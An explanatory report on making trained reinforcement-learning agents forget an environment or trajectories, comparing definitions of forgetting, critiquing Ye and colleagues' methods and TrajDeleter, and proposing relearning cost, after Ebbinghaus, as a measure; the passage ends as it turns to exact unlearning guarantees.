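# Unlearning in reinforcement-learning agents, measured by the steps needed to relearn

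## What it means for a trained agent to forget

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and penalties for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Unlearning changes an agent that has already finished this training so that it no longer does well in one environment, or no longer has one skill, but still does everything else as before. The environment or skill to be forgotten is the target, everything else makes up the retained tasks, and the changed agent is the unlearned agent. The term "reinforcement unlearning" comes from *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed methods for making an agent forget a whole environment.

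It is hard to tell whether a trained agent has forgotten a skill. Researchers use "forgetting" to mean two different things, and an agent can score badly either because it has lost the skill or because it still has the skill but no longer uses it.

### A small gridworld

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach a goal in the top right. Three squares are walls. The agent loses one point for each move, except the move onto the goal, which earns ten points and ends the run. Ye and colleagues used a similar gridworld, but the numbers here are invented for illustration.

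The *state* is the agent's situation, meaning the square it stands on and whatever it can observe of the walls and the goal. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *transition function* determines what happens when the agent takes an action in a state. For example, a step to the right moves the agent to the next square, or leaves it where it was if a wall is in the way. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Moving the walls changes the transition function and so creates a new environment, even though the squares and actions stay the same. Suppose the agent has trained on twenty such grids, and grid 1 is the target.

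The *return* is the total reward over a run. The shortest route takes eight moves, seven of which cost a point while the last earns ten, so the best possible return is 3. An agent that blunders about and arrives on its fortieth move gets −29. Most algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the return of a run τ as

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{i=0}^{T}\gamma^{i}r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for move $i$ and $T$ marks the end of the run. The *Q-function* applies this sum to single choices. In the notation of Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, a paper on making agents forget recorded experience, it is

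$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\mid s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right],$$

the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and follows policy π from then on. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that plays perfectly. On the square beside the goal, the move onto the goal has a Q-value of 10. One square further back, the right move costs a point now and leads to that 10 a move later, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. One square further back again it is 6.2. An agent with correct Q-values needs no separate map of the floor, because on every square it can simply take the action with the highest number.

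In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates these values. The agent stores each experience as a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The same weights therefore store what the agent has learned about grid 1 and about the other nineteen grids, and no part of the network is marked as belonging to grid 1.

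Three different counts are easy to confuse. An *environment step* is one action and the environment's response. An *episode* is a whole run, from the start to the goal or a time limit. A *gradient update* is one adjustment of the network's weights. If an episode lasts 200 environment steps and the program updates the network after every fourth step, it makes 50 gradient updates. Relearning tests count environment steps, because these measure how much fresh experience of the target the agent needed. The "number of steps" that Ye and colleagues report is instead the number of moves the agent takes to reach its goal. In one gridworld experiment it rose from about 19 before unlearning to about 56 afterwards. These figures measure how well the agent plays before and after unlearning, not how long it would take to relearn the grid.

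### Two definitions of forgetting

The usual definition in machine unlearning compares the changed model with one that never saw the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the strict version. Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce many different sets of weights. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model's weights to follow the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Agreement on a finite list of test questions is not enough. Under this *retraining standard*, the unlearned gridworld agent should be indistinguishable from a never-exposed agent, one trained in the same way on grids 2 to 20 alone.

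Ye and colleagues use a different definition, which this report calls the *performance standard*. They treat forgetting an environment as equivalent to "performing deterioratively in that environment". Formally, they look for a new policy π′ that minimises $\|Q_{\pi'}(s)\|_\infty$, the largest absolute Q-value, for states in the target environment, and $\|Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\|_\infty$, the largest change from the old policy's values, for states elsewhere. They appeal to common sense, arguing that a person who has forgotten a place has to search for things that someone who knows it well would find quickly.

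The retraining and performance standards can give opposite results in a gridworld. An agent trained on grids 2 to 20 learns to head for the goal and go round walls, so it will probably reach the goal in eight or nine moves in grid 1, which it has never seen. Because it never trained on grid 1, it meets the retraining standard for perfect forgetting, yet by the performance standard it has forgotten nothing. Ye and colleagues retrained agents from scratch without the target environment in a gridworld, a simulated household and a 3D maze. The agents performed nearly as well in the target as before, and Ye and colleagues concluded that retraining is the wrong standard for reinforcement learning. It seems at least as natural to conclude that most of what made the agents good in the target was never specific to it, so there was little for them to forget.

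Ye and colleagues report that their unlearned agents still did well in five gridworlds not used in training, but failed in the one they were supposed to forget. An agent that had never been exposed to that gridworld would not behave this way. It is hard to see how the unlearned agents could fail so selectively unless something in their weights still distinguishes the target from other grids, though this is an inference from the scores and nobody has confirmed it by examining the network.

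The choice of standard matters when two environments resemble each other. *Data Duplication* (2025) adopts the performance standard and describes an attack that exploits it. The attacker contributes an environment much like a victim's, then asks the developer to erase it. Lowering the agent's performance in the attacker's environment can also lower it in the victim's. Retraining without the attacker's environment would do the victim little harm, because the victim's environment would still be in the training set.

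Some work uses both standards. Gong and colleagues' formal goal is an agent that behaves as if it had been trained without the unwanted trajectories (records of the states, actions and rewards from a run), but in their method they interpret forgetting as worse performance in the states those trajectories contain. Ye and colleagues list their definition as a threat to their study's validity and acknowledge that another definition might give different results.

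### Who wants an agent to forget

Ye and colleagues write mainly for the owners of private environments. A navigation agent trained on street photographs may learn the location of restricted sites, and a recommendation system can treat each user's history as a separate environment. They read data protection law as giving the owner a right to withdraw, though Gong and colleagues, more cautiously, call it uncertain whether approximate unlearning meets the legal requirements. Such an owner needs to keep anyone from extracting facts about the environment from the agent, and poor performance is only a rough proxy for that. An agent that reliably steers away from the goal in grid 1, for example, performs badly but still reveals where the goal is. Ye and colleagues discuss this risk and argue that the randomness in their agents' choices hides the layout.

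Gong and colleagues consider an attacker who edits training trajectories to mislead the agent, and a developer who wants to undo the damage without fully retraining the agent. The developer wants the agent that clean data would have produced, which is the retraining standard. Unlearning that makes the agent perform worse would only further the attacker's goal. Gong and colleagues add that a developer might also want to remove trajectories of doubtful copyright status.

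Other people want to remove a dangerous skill. Xu and colleagues count learned capabilities among the possible targets of unlearning. One of their examples is ToolDelete, which removes a language model's ability to use a chosen tool while trying to keep its other tools working. Another is WMDP, a set of questions that tests a model's hazardous knowledge but not what harm it can do. The retraining standard can be too weak for this purpose, because an agent that never met the dangerous material may still learn the skill from unobjectionable training, just as an agent can become competent in grid 1 by training on the other nineteen grids. The performance standard comes closer, but only if performance stays low when someone tries to retrain the skill.

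### Suppressed knowledge and removed knowledge

A low score does not show that an agent has lost its knowledge. Suppose the agent keeps its Q-values for grid 1 in a plain table instead of a network. It can move from 21 squares and has four actions on each, so the table holds 84 numbers. If we multiply them all by −1, the agent still takes the action with the highest number, but that is now the worst one available, and its return collapses. The table still holds as much information about the walls and the goal as before, and multiplying by −1 again would restore the original values. Setting all 84 numbers to zero also ruins the return, because the agent can then only wander at random, and it erases the information too.

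Xu and colleagues call forgetting "behavioural suppression" when an intervention blocks the output but leaves the underlying influence in place, where someone may be able to recover it. They warn that neither a model's refusal to answer nor a change in its parameters establishes that the influence has been removed. Suppression can be harder to see in a network than in a table. The early layers may still compute the goal's location while an altered last layer turns that result into a bad move.

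### Relearning as a measure of what is left

When the score alone is not enough to judge forgetting, one can retrain the agent on the target and count the environment steps until its return recovers. Knowledge that survives in the weights should reduce that number, because the agent has to relearn only what is missing. Ye and colleagues touch on this in a single remark, that agents that need forgotten environments again "can treat them as new environments" and learn them by fine-tuning. They leave open whether relearning would take as many steps as learning a new environment, since their main measures are the reward, the number of moves to the goal, and how much of the environment an observer can reconstruct from the agent's behaviour.

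In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus addressed the same problem in people in his book *Memory*. Once someone can no longer recite a list, recitation cannot show whether any of it remains. He believed that vanished mental states still exist and can be inferred from their effects, and he compared them to stars below the horizon. He therefore measured these "hidden but yet existent dispositions" by the work they saved in relearning. With himself as the only subject, he memorised series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited between twenty minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them to the same standard.

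If $L$ is the time the first learning took and $L_t$ the time for relearning after a delay $t$, his measure, which he called the saving of work, is

$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}.$$

(This $Q$ is unrelated to the Q-function.) Savings are 1 if nothing was lost and 0 if relearning took as long as the original learning. Ebbinghaus's savings were about a half after an hour, a third after a day, a quarter after six days, and a fifth after a month, when he could no longer have recited much of the material. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

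Carried over to agents, environment steps take the place of study time, and a fresh agent, one of the same design with random weights, supplies $L$. If a fresh agent needs 20,000 steps to master grid 1 and the unlearned agent needs 5,000, the savings are 0.75. It is tempting to say that three quarters of the knowledge is still there, but that takes an extra assumption, which Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, spell out. Suppose memory strength grows in a straight line with study, at a rate ν, so that reaching the required level takes strength $\nu L$. After the delay a fraction $f$ of that strength is left, and relearning has to supply the rest:

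$$\nu L=\nu L f+\nu L_t .$$

Dividing through by $\nu L$ gives $f=(L-L_t)/L$, so the savings equal the fraction retained. The straight line fits Ebbinghaus's data well. Murre and Chessa used it to predict his relearning times after different amounts of first study, and the prediction accounted for 99.75% of the variance. Agents often don't learn at a steady rate. In a gridworld, the return can stay flat for a long time and then climb quickly once the agent happens to reach the goal. Savings of 0.75 would then still mean that relearning took a quarter of the original steps, but they wouldn't measure the share of the knowledge that had survived.

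Low savings can also mislead. The agent with the negated table has complete information about grid 1, but ordinary learning would have to correct the table's entries through experience, which could take as long as filling in a blank table. High savings don't necessarily show that an agent remembers grid 1. An agent trained only on grids 2 to 20 would probably master grid 1 in far fewer steps than a fresh agent, despite having no memory of it.

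## Making an agent forget a whole environment

Ye and colleagues proposed two ways to make an agent forget an environment. Both train the finished agent further using that environment, so the developer still needs access to it. Ye and colleagues think this is reasonable because the developer already had the environment for the original training, and they expect the developer to delete it after the unlearning.

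### Reversing the reward

A developer might first consider reversing the reward. In grid 1 of the earlier example, the agent would gain one point for each move and lose ten for reaching the goal. Ordinary training would teach it to avoid the goal for as long as it can, and its return under the original rewards would fall sharply.

The harm would probably spread beyond grid 1. The agent uses the same weights in all twenty grids, and most of what it has learned is a single habit of heading for the goal and going round walls. Training can most easily keep it from the goal in grid 1 by reversing that habit. The agent doesn't practise in the other grids in the meantime, so nothing corrects the change there. This damage to retained tasks is called over-unlearning. As with the negated table, the agent would also keep the information that the owner wanted removed.

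Practice in the other grids can limit the harm. As a comparison, Ye and colleagues retrained agents from scratch on stored samples from every environment, using the ordinary loss for the retained environments and its negative for the target. These agents did much worse in the target and stayed effective elsewhere, but the procedure uses all the samples of a full retraining. The objective is also strange, because the ordinary loss is a squared difference and training on its negative makes that difference as large as possible. This makes the Q-values in the target as inconsistent as possible, and they may end up too high as easily as too low, so Ye and colleagues' description of it as minimising the agent's reward is not strictly accurate.

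### Decremental reinforcement learning

The first of the two proposed methods, decremental reinforcement learning, fine-tunes the existing agent instead of starting again. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the agent explores the target environment for a fixed number of moves, choosing up, down, left or right with equal probability. It stores each move as it would in ordinary training. This random walk covers more squares than the trained policy, which would take the agent straight to the goal.

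In the second stage the developer fine-tunes the agent with a new loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_u=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s)\|_\infty\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\not\sim S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s)-Q_{\pi}(s)\|_\infty\big].$$

The loss adds the two quantities from the performance standard, the size of the Q-values in the target's states $S_u$ and their change in all other states, each averaged over states. As before, the double bars denote the largest absolute value among the actions. The loss as written uses only the states, although the agent also stored rewards and next states during its walk.

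The first term rewards small Q-values, which drives the agent towards indifference rather than bad play. Take the square to the left of the goal in grid 1, with γ = 0.9 and no walls nearby. The move right, onto the goal, has a Q-value of 10. The move up runs into the edge and wastes a turn, so its value is 8, while left and down are each worth 6.2. The first term is the largest absolute value, 10. If we multiply all four values by −1, the agent picks one of the worst moves, but the first term is still 10 and the loss has not improved. Setting all four to 0 minimises the loss and leaves the agent with no preference among the moves. To obtain the lowest possible return, an agent would need strong preferences for the wrong moves, which this loss would penalise.

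Partly shrinking the values may not change the agent's behaviour. Dividing the four values by ten gives 1, 0.8, 0.62 and 0.62. The first term has fallen by 90%, but the agent still steps onto the goal. In practice the loss acts first on the largest value, lowering the 10 towards the 8 until the two moves tie, so the ranking of the actions is lost first among those with the highest values. Small differences among nearly equal values can still determine what the agent does, and they also affect how quickly it could relearn.

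The method looks even odder when Q-values are negative. Suppose the best action in some state has a value of −12 and the worst a value of −20. The worst action now has the largest absolute value, so the loss starts by raising it. This makes the agent's predictions more optimistic, although Ye and colleagues say in their conference slides that the method works by minimising the agent's rewards in the target. The case may be common, because their gridworld agent collected an average reward of −44 even before unlearning, so many of its Q-values were probably negative. Training still ends with similar values for every action, which leaves the agent little basis for choosing a direction.

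The second term penalises any change in the Q-values outside the target environment. Computing it exactly would mean visiting every state of every retained environment, so Ye and colleagues take a uniform sample of states from them. A state outside the sample therefore keeps its old Q-values only if the network treats it much like the sampled states.

The two terms also conflict whenever the target and a retained task give the network similar inputs. If the square beside the goal in grid 7 produced exactly the same input as the one in grid 1, the network would give both squares the same values. The first term would pull those values towards 0 while the second held them at 10, and no setting of the weights could satisfy both terms.

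Ye and colleagues argue that the values converge when trained on this loss, but convergence does not prove that the target's influence has gone. A stronger guarantee has to be built into the original training. The algorithm in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds noise while it learns from users' episodes to limit how much any one user affects the outcome.

### Environment poisoning

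The second method trains the agent in an altered copy of the target environment, so that it learns from false experience. Another program, here called the poisoner, learns which alterations change the agent's behaviour most.

An alteration changes the transition function. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it should arrive in state $s'$, but the poisoner shows it a different state $\hat{s}'$. In a gridworld, this can mean adding fake obstacles, removing real ones or moving the goal. The poisoner's task is also a reinforcement learning problem, where its state is the agent's current policy and its actions are changes to the target environment.

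1. The poisoner picks an alteration. It usually takes the one with the highest expected reward and sometimes tries another at random.
2. The developer applies the alteration to the target.
3. The agent learns a new policy in the altered target with an ordinary algorithm.
4. The poisoner receives a reward that depends on how the agent's policy changed.
5. The poisoner updates its strategy and starts again, for a number of rounds set in advance.

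The agent's policy after the last round is the unlearned policy. The poisoner's reward in round $i$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_i=\lambda_1\,\Delta\big(\pi_i(s_i)\,\|\,\pi'(s_i)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{s\not\sim S_u}\sum_a \pi_i(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The first part measures how far the agent's choices in the target have moved from one policy to the next. For Δ, Ye and colleagues suggest either a measure based on cosine similarity or the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities to the actions and grows as they diverge. The second part adds up the agent's expected reward from its actions in the retained environments. The developer again samples states from these environments because there are too many states to cover. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two parts.

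Neither part of the poisoner's reward measures the agent's return in the real target. The first part rewards the poisoner for changing the policy, but a different policy is not necessarily worse. Grid 1 may have several shortest routes, and the poisoner would earn a reward if the agent switched from one to another, even though the agent's return would stay the same. A fake wall may do little more damage. If it teaches the agent a detour of two extra moves, and the agent repeats the detour in the real grid, its return falls from 3 to 1. Moving the goal should do much more damage, since the agent then learns to walk to the wrong place.

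The second part is a coarse measure too, because it uses immediate rewards rather than returns. In a grid where the agent loses a point for every move except the one onto the goal, all four actions have the same immediate reward on most squares. The sum can be used to distinguish good moves from bad ones only on the squares next to the goal.

Ye and colleagues justify altering the transitions with a known result about two policies in the same environment:

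$$\rho_{\pi}-\rho_{\pi'}=\sum_{s}\mu_{\pi'}(s)\big(Q_{\pi}(s,\pi(s))-Q_{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))\big).$$

The left side is the difference between their scores. On the right, $\mu_{\pi'}(s)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$, and the bracket is how much value its choice there loses, measured by the old policy's values. On the square beside the goal, for instance, going up instead of right loses 10 − 8 = 2. Ye and colleagues use this equation to derive an upper limit on the difference. They reason that only the transition function can still increase the difference, because the developer has fixed the rewards and starting positions in advance. Altering the transition function is therefore sensible, but an upper limit only shows how bad the new policy could be and doesn't guarantee that it will be bad.

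### How much worse the agents became

Ye and colleagues tested the methods on five kinds of task. Their gridworld resembles the example above. In aircraft landing, the agent avoids obstacles on its way to the ground. VirtualHome simulates household activities. In MazeExplorer, the agent collects keys in a 3D maze and sees only images. The fifth task uses MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and the agent uses a film's identity, year, genre and rating to decide whether to recommend it.

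The agents used small networks trained with DQN, the standard algorithm for training a network to estimate Q-values. The gridworld agent had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, while the household and maze agents had three convolutional blocks and a layer of 512 units. Ye and colleagues also tried two other learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, in the gridworld and found a similar pattern, though those agents earned lower rewards and needed more moves. Each result is an average over 100 repetitions.

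The table gives the average results in the target. "Moves" is the number of moves the agent makes before it finishes the task.

| Task | Method | Moves before | Moves after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Decremental | 19.34 | 55.8 | −44 | −273.5 |
| VirtualHome | Poisoning | 26.34 | 55.6 | 92.88 | 6.48 |
| MazeExplorer | Poisoning | 35.2 | 77.3 | 88 | 21.2 |

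What Ye and colleagues call "the number of steps" is the number of moves an agent needs to reach the goal, not the amount of training it needs to relearn the environment. An agent that needs 55.8 moves to reach the goal might recover its old skill after fifty more moves of training or after fifty thousand, and the table doesn't show how many.

Performance also declined in the other tasks. In aircraft landing, collisions tripled. Recommendation accuracy for the forgotten user fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with one method and 64.41% with the other. The agent only answers yes or no, so random guessing would be right half the time, and an agent that is right on about two thirds of the films may still know something about that user's taste. In one household demonstration, a task that took the agent 10 seconds before unlearning took 1 minute 45 seconds afterward. This demonstration may not be typical,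 because the average number of moves in the household tasks only doubled.

The unlearned agents also performed far better than an agent that chose every move at random, which Ye and colleagues used to represent a completely unlearned agent. The random agent needed several thousand moves per task, and they left it off their charts to keep the other results legible. They don't tie that figure to a particular grid, but 55.8 moves is much closer to the trained agent's 19.34 than to thousands. The scores could mean that the agent kept much of its general navigation skill, which it needs for the retained tasks, or that it kept some knowledge of the target environment.

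The main result held in several variations of the experiment. When Ye and colleagues enlarged the grid from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, the loss of reward in the target grew with both methods. With more obstacles in a 10 × 10 grid, the effect of the decremental method grew between 10 and 15 obstacles and then levelled off, while the effect of poisoning stayed about the same. The agent did worse in the target when the poison was stronger, meaning that the false state differed from the true one in more features. Small random changes to the agent's action probabilities made almost no difference. The agent also still performed poorly in the target when the target changed over time, in a test where it had to forget five successive versions.

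Both methods took about 19 to 20 seconds, compared with 199 seconds for retraining from scratch. Most of the saving probably comes from using about a tenth of the samples. In their slides, Ye and colleagues describe poisoning as the more thorough and computationally demanding method, but the two took almost the same time here. The networks and environments were small, and the ratio could be quite different for an agent that takes weeks to train.

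### Damage to the retained tasks

Ye and colleagues argue that the decremental method is more likely than poisoning to cause over-unlearning, because it deliberately degrades weights that the retained environments also use. Poisoning, they say, "inherently avoids this issue" because the agent is learning something new. The gridworld results give this some support. In two of the retained grids, 18 and 19, agents kept almost the same moves and rewards after poisoning, but not after the decremental method.

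Ye and colleagues' argument that poisoning avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old skills, is weaker than those results. They attribute such forgetting to a shift in the network's inputs, and say poisoning causes no such shift because it alters only the transitions and leaves the states, actions and rewards unchanged. But in the procedure they describe, the agent trains only in the altered target, and the retained environments affect it only through the poisoner's reward, which guides the choice of alterations. A network that trains on one grid for long enough can get worse at nineteen others, even when all twenty use the same kinds of squares and moves.

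In Ye and colleagues' detailed results, poisoning evidently did a little damage to the retained environments. The average reward fell from 87.3 to 84.0 across the nine retained households and from 86.3 to 84.0 across the nine retained mazes. Rewards fell in six of the households and eight of the mazes. These losses are small compared with the collapse in the target environment, and many are hardly larger than the 3% confidence interval they report. The largest was in a household where the reward dropped from 91.28 to 80.72, or nearly 12%.

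Average rewards can also hide changes in behaviour. Ye and colleagues report a "trajectory similarity" for each environment, which presumably compares the agent's routes before and after unlearning. It was 35% in the target maze and between 79% and 90% in the retained mazes. In one retained maze, the similarity was 86% although the reward barely changed, from 83.6 to 83.4. The agent seems to have found new routes about as good as the old ones. Most developers would accept that, but someone who had certified the agent's exact behaviour in a retained task would have to test it again.

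Over-unlearning should be worst when environments resemble each other. Ye and colleagues made two grids that differed in a single square, had the agent forget one, and found no decline in its performance in the other. *Data Duplication*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that unlearning duplicated data sometimes causes significant degradation, so making an agent forget one environment may still hurt its performance in a similar one.

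If the agent does fail in one grid but succeed in a nearly identical one, it must still recognise the first grid by some small detail of its input. Changing that detail might be enough to restore the old behaviour, though Ye and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Reconstructing the environment from behaviour

Scores measure how well the agent still does in the target environment, but an owner who cares about privacy wants to know whether someone could work out the environment's layout by watching the agent. Ye and colleagues test this with an attack they call environment inference. The attacker sees the states, actions, rewards and what the agent does, and tries to recover the transition function, which in a gridworld amounts to a map of the obstacles.

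The attack searches for the agent's training map by trial and selection. The attacker starts with a set of candidate maps, trains an agent to play optimally on each one, and compares these agents with the agent under observation. A map scores well if its agent behaves like the observed one. The attacker keeps the best maps unchanged for the next round, fills the remaining places by splicing together pieces of two earlier maps and adding random changes, and repeats the process. At the end, the attacker takes the map that best explains the observed agent's behaviour.

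In 5 × 5 environments, the attack recovered about 50% of the target before unlearning and about 20% afterwards. Ye and colleagues take this drop as clear evidence that unlearning succeeded. They say the attack is not particularly effective and leave stronger ones to future research. They use it to show a change, and a stronger attack might recover more than 50% from the trained agent.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well a guess would score. We can't say, for example, whether 20% means that the attacker learned nothing from the unlearned agent or that it still learned something. In the five-by-five grid with three walls, an attacker who had never seen the agent could draw a map with no walls and get 22 of the 25 squares right, or 88%. The score must therefore use a stricter measure than the share of squares that match.

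The attack also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which unlearning is bound to make false. It searches for a map on which the observed behaviour would be optimal, so if the agent plays badly on the true map, the search fails whether the agent has lost its knowledge or merely stopped using it. The agent with the negated Q-table from the earlier example would defeat this attack completely. An attacker who suspected the trick could instead search for maps on which the behaviour was as *bad* as possible, and might recover the layout quite well. Environment inference thus tests what this particular observer can learn from the agent's actions. An attacker with a copy of the network could also examine its weights or train it further.

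### The missing relearning cost

None of these results includes a relearning curve, which would show how many environment steps an unlearned agent needs to recover. Ye and colleagues don't report this measurement in their three appendices either, which cover forgetting parts of a single environment, the design of the networks and the other learning algorithms. The paper's conference page links to the code, which would be a natural starting point for adding the measurement.

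Relearning could well take a different number of steps after each method. The decremental method leaves the agent with weak preferences in the target environment, and new experience would have to strengthen the right ones. Poisoning leaves it with confident beliefs about obstacles and goals that aren't there, which experience would first have to overturn. An agent might therefore take longer to relearn after poisoning even if it had kept more of its original knowledge. This is a conjecture from how the methods work, and the published scores can neither support it nor rule it out.

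## Making an agent forget states, trajectories or skills

The unwanted part of an agent's training is often much smaller than a whole environment. A hospital may have to withdraw a few patients' records from the data behind a treatment agent, or new safety rules may forbid one habit of a team of warehouse robots. In such cases, what the agent should forget overlaps heavily with what it should keep. The return also becomes a weaker sign of forgetting, because an agent can lose one route or habit and still collect as much reward as before.

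### A route through a single environment

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues adapt decremental reinforcement learning and environment poisoning to an agent that has trained in only one environment. They describe the aim as forgetting specific aspects of that environment, but the target they define is a single trajectory $\tau_u$, not a set of states. Unlearning should lower the Q-values of the state-action pairs on that trajectory and leave all the others alone:

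$$\min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\tau_u}\big[Q_{\pi'}(s,a)\big],\qquad \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\not\sim\tau_u}\big|Q_{\pi'}(s,a)-Q_{\pi}(s,a)\big|.$$

The loss for whole environments shrank the largest Q-value in each state towards zero. The loss for trajectories lowers only the value of the action that the trajectory contains, and it can lower that value without limit, so the agent comes to avoid that action. On the square to the left of the goal in grid 1, the agent moves up into the edge instead of onto the goal once the value of the move onto the goal has dropped from 10 to below 8.

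Near the start of a route, the same change may not reduce the agent's return. If the agent can set off either upwards or to the right and still reach the goal in eight moves, it takes the other route and its return stays at 3. By this definition, it has forgotten the trajectory without getting worse at the task. The change can do more damage near the goal, because the agent can enter the top right corner only from the left or from below. Lowering the value of the target's last move also damages every other route that ends with that move.

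Ye and colleagues tested both adapted methods in a gridworld. Their chart shows that rewards fell along the forgotten trajectory and held up along the others. The loss they print for the decremental version leaves out the absolute value in the second term, presumably by mistake, since training on it as written would lower Q-values everywhere. To make the agent forget a region, a developer could apply the loss for forgetting whole environments to that region's states, but Ye and colleagues don't report trying this.

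### Trajectories in a fixed dataset

Environment poisoning needs an environment that the developer can alter. *Offline* reinforcement learning has none, because the agent learns only from recorded trajectories. Developers use offline learning where trial and error would be dangerous, as in medicine. Gong and colleagues designed TrajDeleter for offline agents. It needs the trained agent and the whole dataset, split into the trajectories to forget, $D_f$, and the remaining ones, $D_m$.

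Their agents control simulated robots whose joints can move by any amount, so an agent can't simply pick the highest of four Q-values. It has a policy network that chooses an action and a value network that estimates the action's Q-value. In the *forgetting* phase, the developer trains the policy network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_m}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_f}\big[Q^{\pi'}(s,\pi'(s))\big].$$

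The policy learns to choose high-value actions in the remaining trajectories and low-value actions in the ones to forget, $D_f$, with λ setting the balance. The value network must keep learning from the entire dataset, including $D_f$, because the policy can reliably choose low-value actions in the states to be forgotten only if the value estimates there are accurate.

The *convergence training* phase uses only the remaining data, $D_m$. The value network learns to match the original agent's Q-values on that data, and the policy trains using that network. This repairs damage from the forgetting phase. When Gong and colleagues left this phase out and removed 5% of the data, average returns were 1,272 lower for a one-legged hopping robot (a good return is about 3,400) and 576 lower for a two-legged walker, but 122 higher for a running "half-cheetah". The measured forgetting hardly changed in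 any of the three.

The forgetting phase took 8,000 training steps and convergence training took 2,000, compared with a million for retraining from scratch. These are all steps of training on stored data, not environment steps.

### Checking for traces with copies of the agent

Gong and colleagues built TrajAuditor to test whether a trajectory still influences an agent. It compares the unlearned agent with shadow agents, which are copies of the original agent that are known to have learned from the trajectory.

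1. The auditor trains the original agent a little further on the full dataset, five separate times, to obtain five shadow agents.
2. For every state in the target trajectory, each shadow agent picks an action and estimates its Q-value. The auditor repeats this with small random changes to the states, which gives many lists of Q-values for one trajectory.
3. The auditor averages the lists and measures how far each one lies from the average.
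4. The auditor measures the same distance for the unlearned agent's list. If a statistical test marks it as an outlier, the trajectory counts as forgotten.

Gong and colleagues checked the audit on agents retrained without the target trajectories. When the audit classed a trajectory as remembered, it was right 98.9% of the time, but it detected only 80.3% of the trajectories an agent had learned from. It therefore classes about a fifth of an agent's training data as forgotten even before any unlearning.

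They then ran TrajDeleter on the three simulated robots, with agents from six offline learning algorithms, to remove 1% or 5% of the trajectories. They report that it removed 94.8% of the target trajectories on average, although their averages for the three robots (92.7%, 99.5% and 90.5%) come to 94.2%. Training the hopping agents further on the remaining data left 73.8% of the target trajectories detectable. TrajDeleter took three to four minutes, about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining, and its agents' returns differed from those of retrained agents by 0.9% to 2.2%.

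TrajDeleter worked poorly on agents trained with one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P. The audit still detected 40.5% and 47.5% of the target trajectories in the hopping task, and 51.6% and 60.7% in the walking task. These results don't fit Gong and colleagues' suggestion that the audit is at fault because it detects few of the trajectories that PLAS-P agents have learned. An audit that misses remembered trajectories makes forgetting look better than it is, and in the walking task this one detected about 80% of them. It also found almost no traces of the target in PLAS-P agents retrained without it. In the hopping task, it detected 56.3% of the trajectories that the agent was supposed to keep, not far above the figures for the target, so TrajDeleter probably removed rather little there.

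With the other five algorithms, the audit usually detected 0% of the target, which can be lower than for an agent that never saw the data. The audit falsely flagged 7.2% and 9.8% of the target trajectories for hopping agents retrained with TD3PlusBC, but none after TrajDeleter. The unlearned agent's Q-values must therefore be further from the shadow agents' than those of an agent that never saw the data. The audit can't penalise this, because it only tests whether the values differ from those of an agent that remembers. The negated Q-table from the earlier example would pass easily, since the estimated return beside the goal is 10 for a shadow agent and −6.2 for the agent with the negated table.

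Gong and colleagues also used TrajDeleter to undo sabotage. They altered the actions in up to 5% of the trajectories, which cut the average return by 37.0% for the hopper, 7.0% for the half-cheetah and 18.8% for the walker. After TrajDeleter removed the altered trajectories, average returns were within 2% of those from clean data. They don't report how much the agents would have recovered from further training on the clean trajectories alone.

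One of their experiments comes close to a relearning test. They made agents learn and unlearn the same trajectories up to ten times, and the returns never differed from the original by more than 4%. But each relearning phase lasted a fixed million steps, as long as the original training, and they recorded only the return at the end. The return would have been a poor measure of relearning anyway, because unlearning had barely lowered it. A useful test would train the agent on the deleted trajectories again and run the audit every few hundred steps, to measure how many steps it takes before the audit detects them.

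### A guarantee for agents that learn from counts

TrajDeleter's results are only as good as the audit. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* offers a mathematical proof instead, for a much simpler kind of agent. A recommender, for example, serves one user per episode, and any user may later ask the developer to delete their data. Let $A$ be the learning algorithm, $U$ the unlearning procedure, $z_t$ the user to delete and $z'$ a dummy user who takes their place. Unlearning is exact if

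$$U\big(A(z_1,\ldots,z_T),z_t,z'\big)\overset{D}{=}A(z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1},z',z_{t+1},\ldots,z_T),$$

where the $D$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. This is the retraining standard in its strict form.

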